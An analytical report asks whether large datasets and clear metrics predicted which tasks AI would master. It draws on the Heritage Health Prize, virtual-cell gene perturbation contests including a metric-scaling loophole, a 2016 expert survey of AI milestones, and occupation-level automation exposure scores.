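Heritage Provider Network, an American health-care company, offered $3 million for a program to predict how many days each patient would spend in hospital the following year. The Heritage Health Prize ran from 4 April 2011 to 4 April 2013, according to insideBIGDATA's *Health Datapalooza Forum* (2014). Entrants worked with insurance records of about 113,000 anonymous Californians. Bisnow's *Tech Ending Hospital Stays?* reports 1,659 teams and more than 35,000 entries.

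The metric compared logarithms, so that confusing 0 days with 2 cost more than confusing 10 with 12:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ln(p_i+1)-\ln(a_i+1)\big)^2}$$

For patient *i*, $p_i$ is the predicted number of days and $a_i$ the actual number. A team needed an error of 0.40 or less to win the $3 million. Predicting the same well-chosen number for every patient gave an error of about 0.486, and the best team, POWERDOT, reached about 0.461. POWERDOT therefore explained roughly 10% of the variation between patients on the log scale (1 − 0.461²/0.486²), and the prize required about 32%.

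POWERDOT, a merger of former rivals, received $500,000 for coming closest to the target, as Healthcare Innovation's *Trying to Solve Preventable Readmissions with Predictive Analytics* reports. In *$3million Heritage Health Prize Challenge Continues* (2013), Heritage Provider Network promised the leading teams a broader dataset and another chance at the target. It doesn't seem to have awarded the $3 million since.

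### Why more data may not help

Prediction error has three sources, and more data removes only one of them. Write an outcome as *y* = *f*(*x*) + *ε*. Here *x* is everything the predictor knows about a case, *f*(*x*) is the average outcome for cases that look the same, and *ε* is the rest, with an average of zero and a variance of *σ*². A program trained on one sample of data makes the prediction $\hat f(x)$, and $\bar f(x)$ is its average prediction over all the samples it might have trained on. Then:

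$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(f(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. The formula comes from splitting $y-\hat f$ into $\varepsilon + (f-\bar f) + (\bar f-\hat f)$, squaring it and taking the average. The cross terms vanish because $\varepsilon$ and $\bar f-\hat f$ both average to zero and the new noise is independent of the training data.

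Variance is the error from learning on one limited sample, and it shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is the error from using a method that can't represent the true pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Noise is the error that stays the same regardless of method or sample size.

In an invented example, the outcome has a variance of 1, and the available variables account for 0.30 of it. The squared bias is 0.05. The variance term is 0.10 with 2,000 families and is inversely proportional to the number of families.

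| Training data | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 families | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 20,000 families | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 2 million families | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 million families and an ideal method | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A thousand times as much data raises the score by 0.10, and nothing can raise it above 0.30.

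The ceiling is especially low for rare yes-or-no events. Only 6% of the Fragile Families training cases involved an eviction, against 21% for layoffs and 23% for job training. This is one reason *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns against comparing *R*² across the outcomes. If a fifth of families had a 20% risk of eviction and the rest had a 2.5% risk, the average would be 6%. Someone who knew every family's exact risk would still have an *R*² of only about 0.09, because most high-risk families would not be evicted. A score of 0.05 may therefore be closer to the ceiling than it looks, and a forecast that picks out families with eight times the risk of the others could still be useful to a charity.

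It is hard to tell whether noise explains the Fragile Families result. The entries were similar, which suggests that no particular method was at fault. But every team trained on the same 2,000 or so families, so they shared whatever was unrepresentative about that sample, and the contest can't show how much better they would have done with 200,000. A defender of the rule could fairly add that 4,242 families is a small dataset with many columns.

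Noise also depends on what the variables cover. A fact the survey missed counts as noise for anyone using the survey, even if somebody who knew the family might have seen it. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the study's families to find the sources of the errors. They separate errors in learning from errors that no method could avoid with the information it had, including those caused by events after the last interview.

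### Predicting what a gene does

Noisy data is a much weaker explanation for the poor results in one case from biology. Biologists can turn one gene in a cell up or down and count the RNA copies of all the others, which shows how active each gene has become. A method called Perturb-seq does this for thousands of cells at once. A "virtual cell" model would predict the results without the experiment, which could help researchers choose drug targets. Several teams have built foundation models to do this, trained on millions of cells much as language models train on text.

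Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other neural networks. In one experiment, the models learned from the effects of turning up 100 single genes and 62 pairs of genes, then predicted the effects of turning up 62 new pairs. A simple baseline added together the effects of turning up each gene alone. If a gene's activity (on a log scale) is normally 2.0, rises to 2.5 when A is turned up and to 2.3 when B is, the baseline predicts 2.8 for both together. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the baseline.

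Adding the separate effects of changing two genes gives the wrong prediction when the genes interact, and a good model should detect those interactions. None of the models found them better than a baseline that always predicts no change from an untreated cell. For single genes that the models had never seen altered, none consistently made better predictions than the average effect of the genes in the training data. The researchers had asked the models' developers to check the code. The tests covered only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

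A linear model trained on the same kind of experiment in a different cell line performed best. Pretraining on unaltered cells gave only a small benefit. The field had an enormous dataset, but most of it recorded unaltered cells, and the data that helped most was about the task itself.

Other studies reached similar results. Working at Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the leading models with a simple baseline in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. *Systema* found that simple averages performed about as well as established methods across ten datasets, and in July 2026 *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported a similar result on four more. The 2026 review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* is more cautious because foundation models do better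 on the metrics used in some newer benchmarks, and it concludes that "the jury is still out".

### A score that rises without better predictions

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, wanted to give the field its own ImageNet. For its 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge, it measured about 300,000 human stem cells, each with one of 300 genes turned down. Entrants trained on 150 of the genes, and the organisers used 50 for the public leaderboard and 100 for the final test, according to *PRiMeFlow* (2026). More than 1,200 teams took part.

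Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes three metrics: the average error across all genes, whether a model named the right genes as changed, and the perturbation discrimination score (PDS), which checked whether each prediction was closer to the true effect of its own gene than to the effects of others. Almost every model had a larger average error than the baseline. The rules didn't penalise teams for how much larger it was, so the leaders ignored that metric and worked on the other two.

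A model could do better on PDS while its predictions became less accurate. Suppose that turning down gene A changes two other genes by +2 and −1, and turning down gene B changes them by +0.3 and +0.2. A model predicts +0.5 and −0.2 for A. PDS adds up the differences gene by gene, so the prediction is 2.3 away from A's true effect and 0.6 away from B's, and the model fails because its prediction is closer to B. If the prediction is multiplied by ten, to +5 and −2, it is 4.0 away from A and 6.9 away from B. The model then passes, although its average error per gene has risen from 1.15 to 2.0.

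Team Outlier worked out in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) that when predicted changes are multiplied by a large enough number, only their signs matter much to the score. The team scaled up its own predictions and came third. Other entrants went further, and gmdbioinformatics (2025) reports in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* that some transformations of random data outscored the top models. Arc replied that the scaling effect is a property of high-dimensional geometry, not a bug, and that winning still required real biological signal because of the metric for changed genes.

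Both sides had a point, and Arc seems to have taken the complaint seriously. It thought changing the rules mid-contest would be unfair, so it added a separate prize for the best average rank across seven metrics. The overall winners, from the company BioMap, wrote that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines", and they fed simple statistics into their network. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a regression method from 1970 finished 15th.

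Scores can also rise without better performance on the underlying task, which is a different failure from noise. This happened in translation, when a system trained on automatic scores did well on them and badly with human raters. A forecaster who watched only the virtual-cell leaderboard in autumn 2025 would have seen rapid progress, but some of it came from multiplying the predicted values.

### The 2026 results

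The second contest was harder and better scored. Entrants saw only untreated cells from six cell lines and a list of genes to turn down, according to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026). The score combined six metrics. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* that a score of 0 is equivalent to predicting the average response to all the genes, and a score of 1 to matching a repeat of the real experiment. The median score among the 1,458 teams on the validation leaderboard was 0.071. Wang and Yuan's team used an entry produced mostly by AI agents, which a person steered with short messages. It cost about $7,700 and scored 0.220 in the final test, placing 102nd of 807.

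Illumina (2026), which makes gene-sequencing machines, announced in November that it had won Arc's virtual cell competition. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives its score as 0.4399, ahead of 0.3348 for two independent researchers and 0.3263 for the drug company Xaira. The leading teams all started from real measurements of the same genes in other cells and adjusted them. Public data covered 298 of the 300 genes in two other cell lines. Illumina also had its own atlas of altered cells from more than 200 lines, and its lead over second place was five times the gap between second and seventh, which is some evidence that more of the right data helps. But the pair in second place used only public data, and Xaira's foundation model needed the same measurements from other cells that the other leading teams used.

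Arc's analysis found that the models mostly reproduced what cells have in common. Real responses to altering the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.55, while the top ten models' predictions had similarities of 0.77 to 0.89. Some models also predicted far too many changes. A typical alteration affected 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted about 500.

On 1 December Google DeepMind and its partners reported the clearest advance so far. In *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 564 million cells and had it predict only how a response differs from the average. Across 32 test settings it recovered 49% of the achievable signal, compared with 33% for the average response and 31% for the best earlier model of similar breadth. They also used it to search 15,000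 compounds for ones that make thyroid cancer cells easier for immune cells to attack. Some worked in the laboratory, though not equally well in every cell line. The 2025 conclusion that deep models can't beat an average is out of date, but the model still misses about half of the achievable signal.

### How many benchmarks get anywhere

Well-known disappointments are a selected sample too, so they can't show how common disappointment is. The broadest count is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022), which covers 3,765 computer vision and language benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website that collected results. Only 1,935 (51%) had results from three or more dates, and only 654 (17%) had at least five record-setting results spread over a year or more, enough to draw a curve. Some of the 654 had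 several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves in total.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a late jump | 241 | 22% |

A dataset and a metric thus guarantee very little, not even that anyone will keep working on the problem. The count doesn't give a false-alarm rate, though, because the middle group includes benchmarks that AI had solved, ones where it was stuck, and ones that researchers had abandoned. A steady curve also doesn't mean that AI matched people. The neglect is overstated too, since Ott and colleagues estimate that the website included only about a third of the record results in published papers.

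The data ends in 2022 and the website closed in 2025, so an update would need a new source. General models have probably since beaten many of the language benchmarks that looked stuck. The late jumps show that a stalled task can still improve, as CASP scores did when AlphaFold ended a flat decade.

### Unpredictable for anyone

The contest counts against the rule that large datasets and clear metrics predict what AI will master, because the rule wrongly predicted success. A common reply is that nobody could have predicted these children's lives. That is often a fair defence of AI, but it should excuse the rule only where a forecaster could have known beforehand that the outcome was unpredictable.

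Often they could have, by asking whether skilled people with the same information do clearly better than a crude baseline, and whether the outcome comes out the same when someone repeats the measurement. Repeats even give a number. If two measurements share the same *f*(*x*) and have independent noise, the correlation between them is:

$$\text{corr}(y_1,y_2) = \frac{\text{Var}(f)}{\text{Var}(f)+\sigma^2} = R^2_{\max}$$

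If repeated experiments correlate at 0.3, no model can reach an *R*² above 0.3, and even a perfect model will correlate with a single measurement at only √0.3, or about 0.55.

In a contest to predict the effects of cancer drug combinations, the average team's predictions correlated with the measurements at only a little over 0.2, according to *Community assessment to advance computational prediction of cancer drug combinations*. Yet for more than 60% of the combinations, the best predictions were as accurate as a repeat of the experiment. For those combinations, the organisers could show that noise in the measurements limited how accurate the predictions could be.

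In a contest on rheumatoid arthritis, teams used patients' genes to predict who would not respond to a common class of drugs. *Crowdsourced assessment of common genetic contribution to predicting anti-TNF treatment response* reports that teams also submitted predictions that used only clinical facts such as age, and others that used randomly chosen genetic markers. Genetic data did not measurably improve the predictions. The organisers estimated that genetic differences account for about 18% of the variation in response, so anyone who knew that figure beforehand would have expected genetic data to help little.

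For hospital stays, a forecaster could have checked how well professionals do. In 2011 Nazima Allaudeen and colleagues asked doctors, nurses and case managers at a San Francisco hospital to predict which older patients would be readmitted within a month, and none did much better than chance. For life outcomes, the psychologist Paul Meehl had shown in 1954 that simple formulas usually match or beat experts at predicting what people will do, which makes it less likely that a better method would find a complicated pattern.

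Identical twins who grow up together come close to repeating the same childhood, and their exam results at 16 in Britain correlate at more than 0.8. A good deal about a child's grades is therefore predictable in principle from genes, home and school. The Fragile Families variables missed most of it, and the organisers had removed genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. The results show only that grades were largely unpredictable from this dataset.

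Gene experiments pass the check, at least for genes with strong effects, because laboratories can repeat them and get similar results. Protein shapes also passed it, decades before AlphaFold. Passing shows that there is something left to learn, but not when a model will learn it.

### The 2016 entry

| | Life outcomes at 15 | Days in hospital | Effect of altering a gene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data at the start of 2016 | 4,242 families, about 13,000 variables each | Records of about 113,000 patients | Nothing on this scale until 2022 |
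| Metric at the start of 2016 | Squared error | Error on a log scale, with a target of 0.40 | None agreed |
| Forecast under the rule | Arguable | Yes | No |
| Forecast after the check | No, from survey answers | No | No |
| By December 2026 | Not reached | Target not reached | Not reached, 0.44 of the way to a repeat experiment |

The hospital forecast is the clearest false alarm, and an odd one, because the contest had already ended without a winner by 2016. Gene prediction counts as a correct rejection only because Perturb-seq was new. A forecaster who applied the rule in 2022, when the first genome-wide collection came out with more than 2 million cells, would have predicted success, which still had not happened four years later.

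## Tests across many tasks at once

AlphaFold is famous for succeeding and the Heritage Health Prize for failing, so counting such cases can't establish how often the rule works. A better test is a list of tasks written before the results were known. One such list comes from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), in which machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would manage 32 tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker.

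### Thirty-two forecasts

The survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) went to everyone who had published at two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 people, or 21%, replied. They forecast when tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could do them in less than a year if it chose to. Each researcher saw only four of the tasks, so between 24 and 52 people judged each one.

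The questions came in two wordings. Some researchers gave the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The answers often didn't match, though they should have. The first group gave an AI-composed Top 40 hit a 50% chance within ten years, while the second gave it 27.5%.

Levermore (2023) scored the first group's answers in February 2023, using a Brier score:

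$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event *i*, and $o_i$ is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. If a forecaster gives two events a 70% chance and only one happens, the squared errors are 0.09 and 0.49, and the score is their average, 0.29.

Levermore counted 10 of the 32 milestones as reached, and the researchers' probabilities implied about 9. Their Brier score was 0.21. When he randomly reassigned the forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, so the researchers seemed to know something about which tasks would come first. Moving every date 1.5 times further away or closer also worsened the score. But the evidence was thin, because the 0.31 came from a single shuffle and the method rounded probabilities down. For example,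 if a forecast gave a 10% chance after three years and 50% after ten, the method used 10% for all the time in between. AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected at text and code, and slower at games and robotics.

### The forecasts ten years on

The second group's ten-year forecasts came due in June 2026. Because "feasible" allows a lab up to a year, anything AI had done by December counts. In the table below, the "by 2023" verdicts are Levermore's. The later outcomes and the last two columns are new judgements made for this comparison with the results already known, not by Levermore or AI Impacts.

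The fourth column is "yes" if a large labelled dataset and an agreed metric for the task existed at the start of 2016. The last column is also "yes" if the task had a simulator with a clear objective, or an automatic checker, in place of the dataset.

| Milestone | Chance given for 2026 | Reached | Dataset and metric | Or simulator or checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar kinds of object | 50% | By 2023 | Yes | Yes |
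| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 65% | By 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 50% | By 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Answer factual questions | 50% | By 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Write simple Python programs | 50% | By 2023 | No | Yes |
| Win at poker | 70% | By 2023 | No | Yes |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 50% | By 2023 | No | No |
| Answer open-ended questions | 50% | By 2023 | No | No |
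| Answer questions with no settled answer | 40% | By 2023 | No | No |
| Explain its own moves in a game | 30% | By 2023 | No | No |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 50% | By 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Recognise an object after one photograph | 25% | By 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | 50% | By 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 5% | By 2026 | No | Yes |
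| Match the best students in the Putnam contest | 5% | By 2026 | No | Yes |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 50% | By 2026 | No | Yes |
| Outrun people over 5 km on two legs | 30% | By 2026 | No | Yes |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 20% | By 2026 | No | Yes |
| Write a good school history essay | 25% | By 2026 | No | No |
| Beat the best at StarCraft II from screen video | 70% | No | No | Yes |
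| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 90% | No | No | Yes |
| Beat Go champions after as few games as they play | 10% | No | No | No |
| Play any computer game after ten minutes | 25% | No | No | No |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 40% | No | No | No |
| Fold laundry as fast as a shop employee | 55% | No | No | No |
| Assemble any Lego set | 57.5% | No | No | No |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 1% | No | No | No |
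| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 30% | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Decipher a new language from one bilingual text | 20% | Unclear | No | No |
| Run a bank's phone line | 40% | Unclear | No | No |
| Compose a Top 40 hit | 27.5% | Unclear | No | No |
| Imitate a new song by a given artist | 60% | Unclear | No | No |

Some verdicts need defending. The fastest robot in the 2026 Beijing half-marathon ran at a pace that would cover 5 km in under 12 minutes, and no person has run 5 km in less than 12 and a half. AI now proves theorems of top-journal standard, but people have posed most of the questions, and the milestone also requires the machine to choose the theorems. The Atari entry reflects a disagreement with Levermore more than a change since 2023, because DeepMind's Agent57 had already beaten the usual human scores on all 57 games of the standard benchmark in 2020. Nobody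 seems to have published a test that shows whether AI has reached the five unclear milestones. "No" means that no public result meets the description.

On the 27 clear outcomes, the ten-year forecasts have a Brier score of 0.35, worse than giving every milestone a 50% chance. On average, the researchers gave 40% to the milestones that AI reached and 44% to those it didn't. The first group's answers did little better, scoring 0.33 by Levermore's rounding method. Any skill the forecasts showed in 2023 had disappeared by 2026, mostly because AI reached milestones in mathematics decades earlier than forecast and didn't reach Angry Birds, the milestone the researchers had rated most likely.

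Yet the researchers got the total nearly right. Grace and colleagues combined the two groups' answers and found that researchers expected AI to reach 20 of the 32 milestones within ten years. AI reached 19, or more if some of the unclear cases count.

### How the rule would have done

| | Reached | Not reached |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled dataset and metric in 2016 | 7 | 0 |
| One or both missing | 12 | 8 |

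Counting only labelled data, AI reached every milestone for which the rule forecast "yes", but these were only 7 of the 19 milestones it reached (37%). If the coding had no connection with the outcomes, all eight failures would still fall among the "no" forecasts about 6% of the time. So there is probably some signal, but only in the "yes" forecasts, as 12 of the 20 "no" forecasts were wrong.

| | Reached | Not reached |
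|---|---|---|
| Dataset, simulator or checker in 2016 | 14 | 2 |
| None of them | 5 | 6 |

Accepting simulators and checkers doubles the hits and raises the hit rate to 74%, but produces two false alarms, StarCraft and Angry Birds. This version gets 20 of the 27 milestones right, compared with 19 for answering yes every time.

The comparison makes the rule look better than it is. The people who filled in the last two columns of the milestone table already knew the outcomes, and a few entries were debatable. GitHub had plenty of Python code in 2016, for instance, but hardly any of it was paired with a description of what each program should do. The list of milestones is also skewed towards tasks that AI researchers found interesting. It leaves out tasks like predicting evictions or hospital stays, where a dataset and a metric did not lead to success, so the zero in the first table is too favorable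 to the rule.

Three of the failures involve learning from very little data: ten minutes of a game, 20 minutes of Atari, or the number of games a Go champion plays in a lifetime. These milestones rule out a large dataset by definition. They count as correct rejections, but a forecaster could have made them without a theory about data.

### Suitability for machine learning

Thirty-two tasks is a small sample, and economists have tried to score the whole labour market. Most use O\*NET, a US government database that breaks about 900 occupations into some 18,000 tasks.

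One test built on Brynjolfsson and Mitchell's eight criteria for tasks suited to machine learning. The second and third criteria, large datasets and clear goals and metrics, make up the rule this report examines, so the other six are a useful control.

| A task suits machine learning if... | How the criterion looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| It maps well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs | Too narrow, since one chatbot handles almost any text |
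| Large digital datasets of input-output pairs exist or can be created | Helpful, but often unnecessary |
| It gives clear feedback, with definable goals and metrics | Holds up well in mathematics, code and games |
| It needs no long chains of reasoning that draw on background knowledge or common sense | Overtaken |
| Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the decision | Partly overtaken, though a model's explanation may not match how it reached the answer |
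| Errors are tolerable, and nobody needs a provably correct solution | Reversed in mathematics, where proof checking is an advantage |
| The pattern to be learned doesn't change rapidly | Still matters |
| It needs no dexterity, physical skill or mobility | Mostly holds, with exceptions such as running |

Of the eight criteria, the one about reasoning was the most misleading. A forecaster who applied all eight in 2017 would have ruled out olympiad problems and long programming jobs, which turned out to be among the things AI does best.

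Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations and the Economy?*, turned the criteria into a score called suitability for machine learning and applied it to 18,156 tasks. They found that most occupations include some suitable tasks but few consist entirely of them. According to Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, crowd workers rated about 2,000 work activities on 23 equally weighted questions, one of which was whether data was available. Data availability therefore makes up about 4% of the score. The average scores hardly differ between occupations. Steele and Cruz recalculated them and found a range from 2.83 to 3.91 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.11. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, add that the raters were not experts on machine learning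 and may have misjudged what it could do.

The score for suitability for machine learning can be tested against later scores. The most-cited score for language models, from 2023, rates each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes. Its developers compared it with older measures and found a small positive link to suitability for machine learning. With pay and the other older measures held constant, an occupation one standard deviation higher on suitability was about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the language-model score.

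*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) used a different score and got a different result. Three language models rated about 19,000 tasks on four factors that might make a task easy to automate, including how much digital training data exists. Occupations that the 2018 rubric had rated as suitable scored higher on data, as expected. But with the other measures held constant, they scored slightly lower on the four factors combined. That combined index correlates at 0.72 with the time-saving score, so the two measure something similar. The 2018 rubric apparently did identify work with plenty of data, but language models turned out to be useful for other work too.

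### Exposure and reported use

Researchers can also check a score against workers' reported use of AI. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, had three language models rate what AI could do in each occupation at four stages. They then compared the ratings with a survey that asked American workers whether they use generative AI in their jobs. Across the 141 occupations with enough answers, use averaged 45% and ranged from 5% to 87%.

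| Exposure score | Correlation with reported use |
|---|---|
| Machine learning before generative AI | −0.01 |
| Chatbots | 0.40 |
| Reasoning models | 0.57 |
| AI agents | 0.57 |
| Rise from machine learning to agents | 0.71 |
| Rise from machine learning to reasoning models | 0.74 |
| Rise from chatbots to reasoning models | 0.77 |
| Older score: time saved by language models | 0.73 |
| Older score: overlap of job abilities with language modelling | 0.70 |

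The −0.01 in the first row is for a new score that language models produced in 2026, not for the 2017 criteria for suitability for machine learning. It also compares exposure to one technology with use of another. For example, fraud-detection software that a bank has run since 2010 would not count in a survey about chatbots. The row is good evidence that the occupations exposed to the old technology are not the ones adopting the new one, so a forecaster who extrapolated from the successes of 2016 would have looked for adoption in the wrong occupations. The better scores in the table are those that isolate what each new generation of models added.

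### Frey and Osborne's human strongholds

In estimates first published in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne instead asked what would hold computers back. They named three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. Machine-learning experts labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, and a program learned from those labels to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. It used nine O\*NET ratings of how much a job depends on things like finger dexterity, originality, negotiation and caring for others. None of the nine ratings measures data availability.

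The physical bottleneck has lasted best, as the laundry and Lego examples suggest. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues doubt that the creative bottleneck still applies, given how well AI now produces text and images. The evidence on social skills is mixed. Steele and Cruz studied 1.9 million requests to Anthropic's Claude from August 2025 and found heavy use for teaching and advising, which both Frey and Osborne's list and the 2018 rubric had treated as work for humans. Requests involving negotiating or caring for others were rare. People gave Claude more direction when they used it for teaching, so it may have been helping teachers prepare rather than replacing them.

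### Scoring work by whether AI can practise it

The checking version of the rule, which Wei stated as a law, has its own occupation score. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, rated 17,951 O\*NET tasks on how easily someone could build an environment in which a language model practises them by reinforcement learning. Tasks that need a body score zero, which removes 43.9% of them. A language model then rates each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions:

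1. whether a program can verify the result, or only experts who may disagree
2. how cheaply a computer can simulate the setting
3. how much of the relevant information is available in digital form
4. how little the task varies from one instance to the next
5. how few decisions depend on earlier ones
6. how quick and specific the feedback is
7. whether software can do the task without clicking through menus
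8. whether the task leaves behind a product that someone can grade

With $\bar{S}$ as the average of the eight, the index for a task is:

$$RL = \frac{\bar{S} - 1}{9}\times 100$$

Each occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by importance. Data entry keyers score highest, at 76, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks. Dishwashers and stonemasons score zero. Ten years after the Edge essay, none of the score's eight dimensions covers labelled data, because the raters assume that the model has already learned a great deal from general text.

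The index is a loose version of Wei's law because it weights all its criteria equally. A task that nobody can verify but that scores 10 on everything else would get 87.5, higher than any occupation's average. By Wei's reasoning, AI should have almost no chance of mastering it. Mental health counsellors also rank slightly above the middle, which is hard to reconcile with a score meant to favour checkable work.

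The index overlaps heavily with the time-saving score, with a correlation of 0.91. Most of that comes from both scores being low for physical tasks such as bricklaying, which language models can't do. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink kept only the tasks a computer could do, the correlation fell to 0.38. With the version of the time-saving score that people had rated by hand, it was −0.10. The two scores differ most on research, writing and engineering, where a model saves time but the results are hard to check. The checking version makes a distinctive forecast for these tasks, but the paper leaves comparison with actual automation to later work.

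*Who Delegates to AI?* (Lee, Cheon and Kim, September 2026) was a first attempt at such a comparison. Lee, Cheon and Kim collected "skill" files from GitHub, in which people write instructions for an AI agent to do a particular job. They filtered 3.8 million files down to about 888,000 and measured how similar each description was in meaning to every O\*NET task. In the resulting ranking of 748 occupations, programmers and software testers ranked highest and oral surgeons lowest. They then compared this ranking with three others.

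| Other ranking | Rank correlation with agent skills |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning index (an earlier scoring) | 0.56 |
| Language-model time savings, with extra software | 0.47 |
| Observed use of Claude | 0.26 |

They also found little overlap with the occupations Frey and Osborne had rated high-risk. That group and the half of occupations with the most agent skills shared 33% of their combined members, about what two halves chosen at random would share.

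The table appears to favour the checking version, but correlations with use are weak evidence about what AI can do. Any two scores that rank desk jobs above manual ones will agree, and the drop from 0.91 to 0.38 gives an idea of how much agreement this can produce. The people who publish agent files on GitHub are mostly programmers, who write about programming. The method also measures similarity of wording, so it would favour jobs described in office language even if none of the files worked.

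AI use can also be higher or lower than capability would suggest. Hospitals bought mammogram software that didn't help, and people relied on rough machine translation for years before it was good. In the other direction, Lee and colleagues found that among occupations that usually need a master's degree, the better-paid ones had fewer matching skills, even after allowing for what AI tools could do. Those workers may have tasks that are hard to write down as instructions, or they may be in a position to refuse.

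### Rival predictors

The robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that tasks people find easy, such as walking across a room, are hard for machines, while tasks people find hard, such as chess, can be easy for them. In 2024 Ege Erdil, one of the two researchers who divided the credit for ImageNet progress, offered an evolutionary explanation. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, so nearly everyone is good at them and machines have a high standard to match. Abstract skills are recent, and people vary widely at mathematics, which suggests that the brain is far from the best possible design for it and that machines can overtake people with less effort. As Schaal summarises it, Erdil expected AI to automate scientific research, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and management relatively early.

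His predictions about software and mathematics have held up, though the one about software was not bold, since programmers were already using AI every day by 2024. His account also explains why AI could prove theorems before it could do laundry. Counting datasets doesn't explain this, because neither task had one. His account does worse on the successes of the 2010s. Recognising objects is an ancient ability and nearly everyone can follow speech, yet AI matched people on tests of both years before it could write a decent program. Object and speech recognition both had large labelled datasets. StarCraft is also hard for his account to explain, since players differ enormously in skill and AI still hasn't beaten the best.

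Computing power helps more in predicting when AI will progress than in predicting which tasks it will master. It accounts for as much of the progress on ImageNet as algorithms do, and far more than data. The researchers in the 2016 survey had a similar intuition. AI Impacts asked them how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if its inputs had improved more slowly. Their median answers were 50% less if the cost of computing had fallen fivefold instead of twentyfold, 50% less with half the progress in algorithms, and 40% less with half the effort on datasets. These are guesses about changes of different sizes, so the gap between 50% and 40% means little. A forecaster who watched only computing power would have expected roughly the right amount of progress, but would have had no reason to expect AI to master essays before Angry Birds.

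A more recent idea is that the choice of task matters less than people assume. A 2026 paper by Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and colleagues at MIT distinguishes "crashing waves", where AI suddenly masters a narrow set of tasks, from "rising tides", where it improves at nearly everything together. Workers judged AI's attempts at more than 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. On tasks that take a person three or four hours, the success rate rose from about 50% to about 65% between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and AI improved broadly across tasks. If progress is that broad, whether a particular kind of report or memo has its own dataset hardly affects when AI can write it.

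The 2016 milestones fit this picture fairly well. AI has reached 11 of the 12 clear milestones in language, mathematics or code, all but the best-seller, and only four of those 11 had a labelled dataset and a metric. It has reached eight of the other 15, which are mostly games, images and robots. The MIT study covers only text, so it can't explain the second group, and it would have been remarkable to predict in 2016 that AI would do best on text.
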